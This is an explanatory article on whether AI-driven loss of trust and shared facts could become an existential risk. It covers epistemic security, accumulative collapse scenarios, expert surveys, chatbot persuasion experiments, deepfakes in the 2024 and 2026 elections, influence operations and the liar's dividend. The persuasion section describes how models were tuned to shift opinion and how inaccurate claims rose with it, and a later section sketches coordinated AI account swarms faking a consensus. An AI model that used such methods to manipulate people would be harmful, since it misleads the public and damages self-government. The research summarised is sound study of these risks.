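# Could AI-driven loss of trust and shared facts leave societies unable to govern themselves?

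## How could lost trust stop a society from governing itself, and why would that be an existential risk?

A society governs itself when its public can find out what is happening, settle on a response and replace leaders who fail. This depends on trust, because almost nobody counts the votes, sequences the virus or audits the bank in person. People rely on officials, scientists and reporters who do, and it helps a great deal if their neighbours rely on roughly the same ones. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence could weaken this trust by making false evidence easier to produce and true evidence easier to dismiss. A few go further and count the damage among existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

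To get from a fake video to the end of humanity's prospects, the argument needs three separate claims. The mildest is that AI makes collective decisions worse, as when voters back a policy because of a false belief or a parliament spends a year on a fabricated scandal. A stronger claim is that AI stops a society from acting together in a crisis, leaving people unable to agree that a threat exists or unwilling to follow anyone's instructions about it. The strongest is that the society permanently loses its ability to act together.

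Each of these needs separate evidence. If a chatbot shifts people's opinions in an experiment, that bears on the quality of their decisions but doesn't show whether the same people would ignore a flood warning. If a country botches its response to an epidemic, it has failed to act together once, and its voters may then throw out whoever was responsible. For the failure to be permanent, something would have to stop such repairs from working. The power to replace leaders therefore belongs in the definition, because a public uses it to undo its mistakes, including mistakes about whom to believe.

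Many people share some version of this worry. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, warns that people could use persuasive AI to flood public debate with lies and so undermine collective decision-making. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that democracy is a conversation and conversation depends on language, so machines that command language could destroy democracy. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt think social media has already broken up the public's shared picture of events, and they expect AI to make this worse. The philosophers Elizabeth Seger and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have described in more detail how the damage might lead to a catastrophe.

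### Epistemic security

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security, Seger's central term, as a society's "ability to reliably avert threats to the processes" by which people produce, distribute and assess reliable information. Because the definition concerns processes, a society where many people hold wrong opinions can still count as fairly secure, as long as its laboratories, courts and newsrooms work and most people can tell which of them to believe.

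They identify four trends that strain those processes. Hostile actors, and "blunderers" who mean no harm, can interfere with public decisions more easily than before. Information is so abundant that attention is scarce, and publishers sacrifice accuracy to attract it. Insular communities that reject challenges to their views form quickly and last. New technology makes it harder to judge whether a source is trustworthy. None of these trends strictly depends on AI, but AI could accelerate each of them.

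Seger's *Exploring epistemic security*, a magazine article from December 2022, explains how losing trust and shared facts can stop people from acting together. People who are short of time judge a claim by shortcuts, such as how many others seem to believe it and whether their friends do. Automated accounts can make a claim seem more widely believed than it is. People who receive conflicting information then reach conflicting conclusions, which is enough to undermine a response that needs nearly everyone to take part. If they have also stopped trusting experts and authorities, it becomes hard for anyone to correct them.

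A public can also fail by acting on a danger that does not exist. In 2017 two men shouted at each other on an underground platform at Oxford Circus in London. The official terrorism threat level was "severe" at the time, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter, and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Nobody planned that panic, but Seger worries about what a planned one could do, above all in financial markets, where fear does damage even when it is unfounded.

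### A rising requirement

*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) argues that the "threshold level" of epistemic security, the level a society needs to prepare for or respond to the crises it faces, is rising. This argument does not depend on the present situation being dire or on the threats getting much worse.

Suppose a society's epistemic security could be scored out of 100, and its score stays at 60 for decades while the score it needs rises from 50 to 70. The society starts with 10 points to spare, has no margin halfway through, when the requirement reaches 60, and ends 10 points short. An annual survey of trust would have shown no decline, because the society's newspapers, scientists and voters are as good as they were at the start.

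The requirement might climb because worse hazards leave less room for disagreement. A country can get through a mild disease while a third of its people ignore the advice, but it might not get through a deadly, fast-moving one if as many people ignored it. AI could raise the requirement by helping people build new weapons. It could also lower the actual score by making the information people use less reliable, or raise the score by helping them check facts.

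Seger's argument is hard to test because it depends on the gap between the ability a society needs to govern itself and the ability it actually has, and nobody has measured either. Neither steady nor falling trust would therefore settle whether she is right. It seems plausible enough that societies need more of this ability than they used to, but whether the need is outpacing their actual ability is close to a guess.

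Distrust does not have to be permanent to contribute to an existential catastrophe. A society whose trust has fallen below the level it needs to act together fails to do so in a crisis, and the crisis itself can cause the irreversible harm. For example, an engineered pandemic could kill everyone because governments could not organise a quarantine, even if trust might have recovered within ten years. On this route, distrust only has to be severe when a large enough hazard occurs.

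### Crises on paper

Seger and her colleagues study these failures using hypothetical crises. In the workshops behind the 2020 report, participants wrote plausible scenarios, mapped how information would move between the people and institutions involved, and red-teamed them, looking for weak points as an adversary would.

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) updated the method for Britain. Demos, a British think tank, published the report in January with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. It defines epistemic security more broadly, as a society's collective ability to "yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information", but its main additions are worked cases and a list of places to intervene. Thirty experts from industry, universities and government met in September 2025 and developed four scenarios. In one, a far-right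 group carries out a chemical attack, and deepfakes (images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen) make a minority appear responsible, which sets off retaliation. In another, corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence cause the legal system to break down. In a third, a foreign technology power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

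The remaining scenario is a bank run, and Seger (2026), in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, goes through it step by step:

- Hostile states spend a long time eroding confidence in British banks, with exaggerated stories that have some basis in fact.
- Investigators uncover small but real thefts from accounts, and propagandists present them as proof of a cover-up, so official reassurance stops working.
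- Panic spreads through messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures.
- Customers rush to move their money and the banking systems buckle under the load.
- One bank asks the Treasury for emergency support, and the public takes this as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

The run sustains itself, and by the last step a true report has the same effect as a false one. Seger cites a 2019 precedent in which rumours on WhatsApp prompted Metro Bank customers to withdraw their money. The bank was solvent, but its falling share price gave the rumours enough basis in fact to be believed. She also notes that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy, which would leave the Treasury in a weak position to reassure depositors.

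The experts tried interventions on their maps and found that no single one was sufficient. Seven areas came up in all four scenarios: local news, media literacy, ways to verify where content came from, cybersecurity, managing AI risks, crisis protocols for online platforms, and government planning for information failures as well as physical ones.

Scenarios can show that each step in a chain of events is possible, and often that it has happened somewhere, but they cannot show how likely the whole chain is. A story with five plausible steps is much less probable than any one of them. Seger credits earlier exercises with anticipating the communication failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and dynamics like those of the 2024 Southport riots in England, where false stories about an attacker's identity spread before officials had released the facts. According to Distillations/Constellations' *dinner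 parties and information ecosystems* (2026), a newsletter that discussed the report, one scenario from 2018 was a pandemic with disinformation and speculation about its origin. That match counts in the exercises' favor, but a fair assessment would also count the scenarios that never came true. The four new scenarios, as Seger describes them, are national disasters, so they bear on whether a country can act in a crisis, but not on whether the damage would be permanent.

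### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could lead to existential catastrophe. Under the more familiar "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Her standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that takes over the world's resources, humans included, to make paperclips. Under the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up over time, "gradually weakening systemic resilience until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which look minor individually but are significant in total.

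One of her aims is to close a divide in the field. Researchers have tended to separate AI's existential risks from its social or ethical ones, such as misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the social risks can add up to an existential one, and people who work on the two have been studying parts of the same problem.

She explains this accumulation in four stages, drawing on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone.

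The first stage is a *perturbation*, an initial disturbance such as a bug in one AI model or a batch of corrupted data. In *propagation*, the disturbance spreads through the connections between systems, much as one trading error can set off a string of automated responses across a financial market. In a *cascade*, the effects grow as they spread. A failed component shifts its load onto others, which then fail too, or one AI system's error grows as other systems build on its output. Feedback loops can amplify the disturbance with each pass. The last stage is a *transition*, when the whole system reaches a critical threshold and a small extra push moves it abruptly into a different state.

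In the decisive case, a single superintelligent system causes a disturbance so widespread that nothing can counter it. In the accumulative case, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a different part of society, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh depicts this path as a zigzag, with partial recoveries but rising fragility overall.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is nearly impossible, and people cannot be sure that a friend's message really came from that friend. Criminals get into homes through smart mirrors and refrigerators. AI has made it easier to develop deadly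 pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and the world economy has split into rival American and Chinese blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets crash, and protests and riots follow. People divided by years of disinformation turn on each other, and distrust hampers efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

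In this scenario, the attack on the grids triggers the catastrophe, and distrust makes it harder to respond. Without the distrust, the lights would still go off and the markets would probably still crash, but governments would have a better chance of organising repairs and being believed when they announced them. If the attack never happened, society would be miserable and its public debate hopeless, but it would not have collapsed, or at least not yet. The scenario also includes mass unemployment and wars, so it is hard to say how much the epistemic damage contributes.

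The weakest part of the scenario is its last step, from collapse to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that the combined failures make recovery extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility, but she does not explain what would keep survivors from rebuilding. To the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity's prospects, she replies that the modern world is tightly connected.

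She also considers the objection that her model is too complex to help anyone assess or reduce the risk, because nobody can track how dozens of small disruptions interact over decades. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it matches the world, whereas the paperclip story is elegant but leaves most of the world out. Researchers who accept the complexity can build systems to monitor compounding effects and early warning signs, and can test the hypothesis with computer simulations.

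This is a fair research plan, but it only half answers the objection. The monitoring she proposes would have to detect when society is nearing a critical threshold, and she hasn't measured the thresholds. She lists factors to consider in setting them, such as historical precedents and expert opinion, in a footnote, but leaves the task outside the paper's scope. Without a threshold, it is hard to tell a society on its way to collapse from one going through a bad patch. The zigzag makes this harder, since a recovery fits the hypothesis about as well as a decline does. In her defence, nobody has measured the probability of a paperclip maximiser either, and she concludes only that she sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

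### What experts expect

Because so little has been measured, the next best evidence is informed opinion. Between September and November 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries to judge 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own over several rounds. One of the risks was "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". The definition describes personalised, AI-generated misinformation that shows people only what fits their existing beliefs and so weakens social cohesion and political processes.

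Among the experts, 21.6% included this risk in the three that worried them most for the five years to 2030. It tied for fourth place with dangerous AI capabilities, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), concentration of power (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22.1%). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have drawn 12.5%, so the experts chose this one more often than chance would predict, though most did not include it.

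The experts also estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be, this time only for risks they knew well. Loss of consensus reality was not among the five with the highest average severity. Even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the panel gave every one of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within the five years. Only five stayed above 10% in that case, and this was not one of them, which puts it somewhere between the two figures. (A 12.8% estimate in the same study belongs to a different category, errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, and assumes no new precautions.)

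The participants disagreed widely in their written comments. One wrote that without consensus reality "you can't have functioning markets, democracies, or international law". Another, commenting on false information more generally, thought the extra harm was limited, because people already know little about public affairs and pick up falsehoods from mainstream sources such as television news.

The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues caution that their participants are not forecasters with a track record, that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that in earlier research domain experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters did. "Catastrophic" harm is also less severe than "existential" harm. On the study's scale, it starts at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, or, for harmful content, at a breakdown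 of society, such as civil war. Countries have recovered from all of these before, and the survey did not cover whether they would recover again.

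## Does AI persuasion change beliefs and elections?

Some researchers who study misinformation agree with the survey participant who expected little extra harm from AI. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about generative AI were overblown. Commentators feared that it would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing, and tailored to each reader. The three researchers gave separate reasons for doubting that any of these changes would have much influence.

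More misinformation would not necessarily lead people to read more of it. Falsehoods are already free and plentiful online, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small, vocal group consumes most of the misinformation, and its members tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. They can already find the false stories they want, so they would gain little from having more to choose from, and they would have no more time to read them.

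Photoshop made convincing fakes possible long before AI did, and forgers often don't bother to make them. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would never see fakes improved by AI. AI can also help journalists do better work. Because reliable content is far more common than misleading content, the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news to shift the balance between the two.

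The cost of getting personalised misinformation to its targets limits propagandists more than the cost of writing it. Earlier research on political advertising found that tailoring a message to its audience has small effects at best.

Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media. They also set aside as "entirely speculative" the possibility that chatbots could build relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. In a 2025 essay, *Don't Panic (Yet)*, written after a year of elections around the world, Simon and Altay still thought the fears went beyond the evidence. By then, however, other researchers had begun to measure what happens when people talk politics with a chatbot.

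### What a nine-minute conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They measured the persuasive effect by comparing participants' average opinion after the conversation with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

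That effect averaged 9.4 points across the conditions they tested. Conversations lasted about nine minutes, although participants could have left after two exchanges and still been paid. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the GPT-4o conversations' effect remained, so a 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points.

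The researchers then looked for what makes a model persuasive. Post-training, which follows a model's initial training on a mass of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. Their most successful method trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change a person's mind. The chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the most promising. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model, so a propagandist would not need a leading company's best model.

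Changing the wording of the instructions raised persuasiveness by up to 27%, from an average shift of 8.34 points with a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible to 10.60 points with an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. Some techniques that political psychologists regard highly, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

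Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, even when the researchers gave the models a participant's age, ideology, party and own explanation of their view. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right to doubt that personalisation would add much. Their expectation that persuasion in general would remain difficult seems less accurate, because a conversation that moves people by 9 points has a large effect by the standards of political messages.

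The claims that made the models persuasive were often wrong. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be inaccurate.

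The falsehoods do not seem to cause the persuasion. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. More likely, a model told to produce a great many facts runs out of accurate ones and starts producing false ones. It is slightly reassuring that the falsehoods may not be a deliberate tactic, but listeners still receive them.

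The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. Hackenburg and colleagues' trend line predicts that persuasion rises by only about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. Post-training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. But developers keep their post-training methods private, and there may be a ceiling on how far anyone can be persuaded, so it is hard to estimate from the older results how much more persuasive the 2026 models are.

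### The same ability can correct falsehoods

In the best-known experiment on AI persuasion, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, *Science*, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to the evidence each person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker reviewed a sample of 128 claims made by the model and found one misleading and none false.

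This undermines the idea that some people are beyond the reach of evidence. It also shows that a model can be both persuasive and accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and committed believers at home may never start a conversation with a chatbot that challenges their beliefs. Conspiracy theorists also have less reason to trust a chatbot once they know somebody designed it to change their minds.

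Some people do seek out corrections. Of the Americans who used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections, 71% used them to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). The survey did not test whether the chatbots' answers were accurate.

### Why a large effect can leave an election unchanged

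Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk politics with a chatbot, and Hackenburg and colleagues question how many would sustain such demanding conversations otherwise. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts helped to write, concluded that AI-generated content can change beliefs as effectively as human-written content in experiments, but that documented real-world use of AI for manipulation was not yet widespread.

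The average shift across an electorate is the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by the average shift among those voters. The same 10-point shift in the laboratory would therefore move the electorate's average by 0.1 points if 1% of voters had the conversation, and by 3 points if 30% did. The sceptics' case depends on exposure being low, and exposure can change quickly.

*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 US adults from mid-October. About half of adults used chatbots for some purpose, but only 8% used them for information about the elections. If chatbots had moved that whole 8% by 10 points in the same direction, the average across all adults would have moved by 0.8 points. Of that 8%, 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. They make up about 3% of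 adults, so a 10-point shift among them would have moved the average by 0.3 points.

Even those figures probably exaggerate the effect in 2026. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to win votes for a candidate, and much of any shift would fade before polling day. If rival campaigns both used persuasive chatbots, their effects would partly cancel out.

On the other hand, people who never ask chatbots about an election may still ask about taxes or immigration. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults in April, about 56% said they never used chatbots for information about politics, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. If somebody tilted the political answers of every popular chatbot the same way, and this shifted opinion among that 44% by 10 points, average opinion would move by 4.4 points. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but low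 use of chatbots for election information would not prevent it.

A shift in opinion does not always change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 out of 100 will still vote for the other side. If support were spread evenly across the scale, a 10-point shift would move one person in ten past the midpoint, but it would move fewer if most voters were already near one end or the other. But a few changed votes can decide a close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million.

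### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Before the 2024 elections, many commentators predicted a large number of deceptive deepfakes. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected from that year's campaigns around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Public reports will miss some fakes that spread in private messages, but if there had been as many as predicted, reporters would probably have found more than 78.

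American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the midterms of November 2026, more than 3,000 times what they spent in the 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites a report by the journalism institute Poynter. The comparison implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the 2026 ads.

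Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), a count from early September, includes ads with AI visuals as well as deepfakes of candidates, so the ads it counts are not necessarily deceptive. The researchers found the ads through news reports, through disclaimers and by watching for signs of AI themselves, and they stressed that they must have missed some. No federal rule requires campaigns to disclose the use of AI, and 69% of the 164 ads they had identified carried no disclosure.

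Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the $187 million spent on known AI ads was less than 3% of it. If AI-made ads work about as well as other ads, a share that small would probably not have a visible effect on the national result.

The most striking case was the Texas Senate race between Democrat James Talarico and Republican Ken Paxton. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) used a deepfake from this race to illustrate the risks of AI campaign ads. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates in the country. His side was also heavily outspent, with 27% of the ad money in early October and 33% later in the month. But he became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988.

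Republicans suffered heavy losses elsewhere too. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that their strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. The election result in Texas can't establish the headline's claim that the ads didn't sway voters, because we don't know how Talarico would have done without them.

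An election result alone cannot show whether deepfakes affected the vote. Suppose a candidate targeted by deepfakes wins by 52% to 48%. The fakes may have lowered the candidate's share from 54% without changing the winner. They could also have raised it, if voters resented the fakes and rallied to the candidate, or had no effect at all.

Comparing Talarico with candidates who faced fewer deepfakes would not reliably show what effect the deepfakes had. Opponents spend money attacking candidates who might win, so the candidates targeted by the most deepfakes may do well because they were already strong. A national swing towards the Democrats could also have hidden any damage. A campaign could measure the effect of its own AI ads by running them in some randomly chosen media markets but not others, then comparing the votes.

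The Texas result counts against the more dramatic predictions. If deepfakes could move a whole electorate by 10 points, it is hard to see how Talarico would have won such a Republican state while his opponents outspent him by at least two to one. But the result would not reveal an effect of one point. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reports that experts also worried that the real harm lay in deeper divisions and lost trust, which a vote count does not measure.

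### Faking a consensus

Political ads come from a known side in an election. An influence operation is an organised and usually hidden effort to change what a public believes. It can run for years and need not favour any candidate. In August 2024 OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that an Iranian operation had used to write articles and social media comments about the US presidential election and other subjects. Most of the posts OpenAI identified received few or no likes, shares or comments.

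That operation supports the sceptics, since easily produced text did not bring its operators an audience. OpenAI reported on Iranian operatives again in October 2026, so such groups have not given up. But a company's reports cover only the operations it catches on its own service. They would miss operatives who run an open model on their own computers, and undetected operations may also be more effective.

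Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues describe what a more capable operation might look like in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They use "swarm" to mean a large group of AI-run accounts that keep stable identities, remember past exchanges and coordinate with one another. The accounts could join real communities, pick up local slang, and try many versions of a message to see which one spreads. Platforms caught many older networks of automated accounts because the accounts repeated the same slogan, but those in a swarm would not all have to do so.

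The swarm would mainly create a false impression of what other people think, which would mislead anyone who relies on the shortcuts Seger describes. A parent who reads one stranger's complaint about a vaccine may ignore it. But if forty apparent neighbours in a local group make the same complaint over several months, the parent may conclude that doubt is normal in the area, and real neighbours who disagree may stop saying so.

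Experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues cannot detect this. They vary what one chatbot tells one person and leave the rest of that person's social world unchanged. They could therefore underestimate the influence of a swarm, which might spread from the people it convinces to others who never encountered a fake account. They could also overestimate it, because a passing comment from a stranger holds attention for much less than nine minutes. A better test would place fake accounts in some online groups and not in others, then measure what members believe and what they think their neighbours believe. It would be hard to run without deceiving members, because those who knew about the fake accounts would no longer be reacting to an apparent consensus.

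A swarm could also reach more people than chatbots do. Only 8% of American adults asked a chatbot about the midterms, but a swarm could reach anyone who reads the comments, even if they never choose to talk to a machine. It would have to get past the platforms' defences and hold people's attention. Past operations have mostly failed to hold attention.

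## Is AI eroding trust in evidence and institutions?

AI fakes could do harm even if they persuaded nobody, because people who know that convincing fakes are easy to make have a reason to doubt genuine recordings too. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford Law School, told Walker that he worries more about this doubt than about fakes fooling people.

Fake recordings may turn voters against an innocent politician, but voters can also keep a guilty one in office by dismissing real evidence. Suppose a minister is filmed taking a bribe, and the minister's supporters decide that the footage is fake and vote as they would have without it. A study that counted only changed votes would miss the harm, which is that the public lost a chance to remove a corrupt leader.

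### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake.

An invented example shows how fakes can weaken video evidence. A viewer thinks it 50% likely that a politician took a bribe, and then sees a video of it. A genuine video would surface for 20% of guilty politicians, and a fake for 0.2% of innocent ones. Among 1,000 guilty politicians and 1,000 innocent ones, there would be 200 real videos and 2 fakes, so the viewer should now be 99% sure the politician is guilty. If fakes become so easy to make that one surfaces for 10% of innocent politicians, there would be 100 fakes alongside the 200 real videos, and the same video should leave the viewer only 67% sure.

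This viewer reasoned correctly both times. But a liar can gain the same benefit while fakes are rare if viewers think they are common. If fakes surface 0.2% of the time but the viewer believes the rate is 10%, the viewer ends up 67% confident when the evidence supports 99%.

A trusted checker can restore most of the weight that video evidence has lost. Suppose a newspaper's experts examine each video and approve 95% of the real ones and 5% of the fakes. Out of 200 real videos and 100 fakes, they would approve 190 real ones and 5 fakes, so their approval should raise a viewer's confidence that a video is real from 67% to 97%. A viewer who doesn't trust the newspaper would stay at 67%.

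People already dismiss videos as fake. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur a failed military coup (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, *The Liar's Dividend*, 2024). In American courts, Elon Musk and some of the January 6 rioters questioned whether video evidence against them was AI-generated, according to *Misunderstood mechanics*, a Brookings article from before the 2024 US election. Voters lack the procedures for exposing forgeries that courts have had centuries to develop.

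### Does crying fake work?

Schiff and colleagues ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as fake, while others saw no response. In one version, the politician appealed to general uncertainty about what is real, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents.

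When participants had read about the scandal in text, both versions raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). Political psychologists consider that a medium effect. In the first experiment, 44% of the people who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim that the story was fake. Even supporters of the other party became less opposed to the politician.

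Video was much harder to dismiss. Two of the experiments showed some participants the scandal on video, and calling it a deepfake failed to raise support in three of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. But the later experiment also took place just after an election and recruited people from a different website, so growing awareness may not explain the change.

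The liar's dividend may also predate deepfakes. Politicians who called a story fake won more support than those who apologised, but not clearly more than those who simply denied it, and politicians have always been able to deny things. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking can eliminate the gain in support.

Video generators have improved greatly since 2022. If viewers now expect more fakes, the bribe example implies that falsely calling a real video a deepfake should work better than it did. The most reassuring result of these experiments, that video evidence resisted such claims, is therefore also the least safe to apply to 2026. Repeating the video tests with today's viewers could show whether that result still holds.

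### Has trust fallen?

Most of the fall in Americans' trust in the news and the federal government came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In Gallup's polls, the share with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 34% in 2022, and then to 28% in 2025. In a series that the Pew Research Center maintains, the share who trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time fell from 77% in 1964 to 20% in 2022, and then to 17% in 2025.

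Any loss of trust since 2022 is hard to attribute to AI, because generative AI reached nearly everyone at about the same time, which leaves no comparable group without it, and other events in those years could also have affected trust. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the president and the administration repeat many falsehoods about American elections. Such claims could lower trust even without AI. AI could also have lowered trust more than the polls indicate, if something else was raising it at the same time.

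The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* argues that AI did not disrupt the 2024 election but that its misuse is gradually eroding trust in elections. That may well be true, but long-running surveys can't confirm it.

Polls about AI misinformation mostly measure worry. Before the 2024 election, 53% of Americans expected such misinformation to affect who won, but Brookings pointed out that there was no evidence yet that it would. Many people were also worried about fakes before the current tools existed. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 90% of Americans said that altered videos and images cause confusion. That percentage could not rise much further, so it would be a poor measure of any harm done since.

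Still, worrying about fakes can itself do harm. Brookings cites research finding that news coverage of "fake news" lowered trust in the media. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

### What warnings do to readers

Warnings about AI fakes could teach people to spot them or just make people doubt everything. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, researchers showed some participants short videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, including to make political disinformation. Afterwards these participants judged more online news to be false but were no better at telling false stories from true ones.

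Both can happen. For example, a reader who looks at ten true stories and ten false ones might reject four of the true stories and six of the false ones before the warning. If the reader rejects five true stories and seven false ones afterwards, they have caught one more fake but also rejected one more true story.

Doubt may also send people to sources they consider reliable. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two short quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the other asked them to name the country where each picture was taken. The AI quiz was so hard that its takers got only 28% of the answers right, when guessing among the four options would have got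 them 25%.

Those who took it became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in news outlets and social media platforms fell by about 0.05 standard deviations on average (an earlier summary gave 0.1). They trusted even the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* a little less, yet they visited its pages 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

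This makes sense if readers compare sources. Suppose a reader rates a newspaper's reliability at 9 out of 10 and a social media feed's at 5, then lowers the ratings to 8 and 2 after learning about AI fakes. The reader now trusts the newspaper less but has more reason to choose it over the feed. Campante and colleagues conclude that AI misinformation need not make trust collapse, as long as good outlets keep helping readers tell real content from fakes.

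The participants were unusually likely to react this way, since about 94% subscribed to the newspaper and they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3 on average. Visits rose among heavy readers but not among light ones. People who trust no newspaper have no such source to turn to, and people who trust a dishonest one may rely on it more. If every group became more loyal to its own source, each outlet would keep its subscribers, but the country could still end up with fewer shared facts.

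The change in attitudes may not last, either. A further survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no detectable effect on concern or trust.

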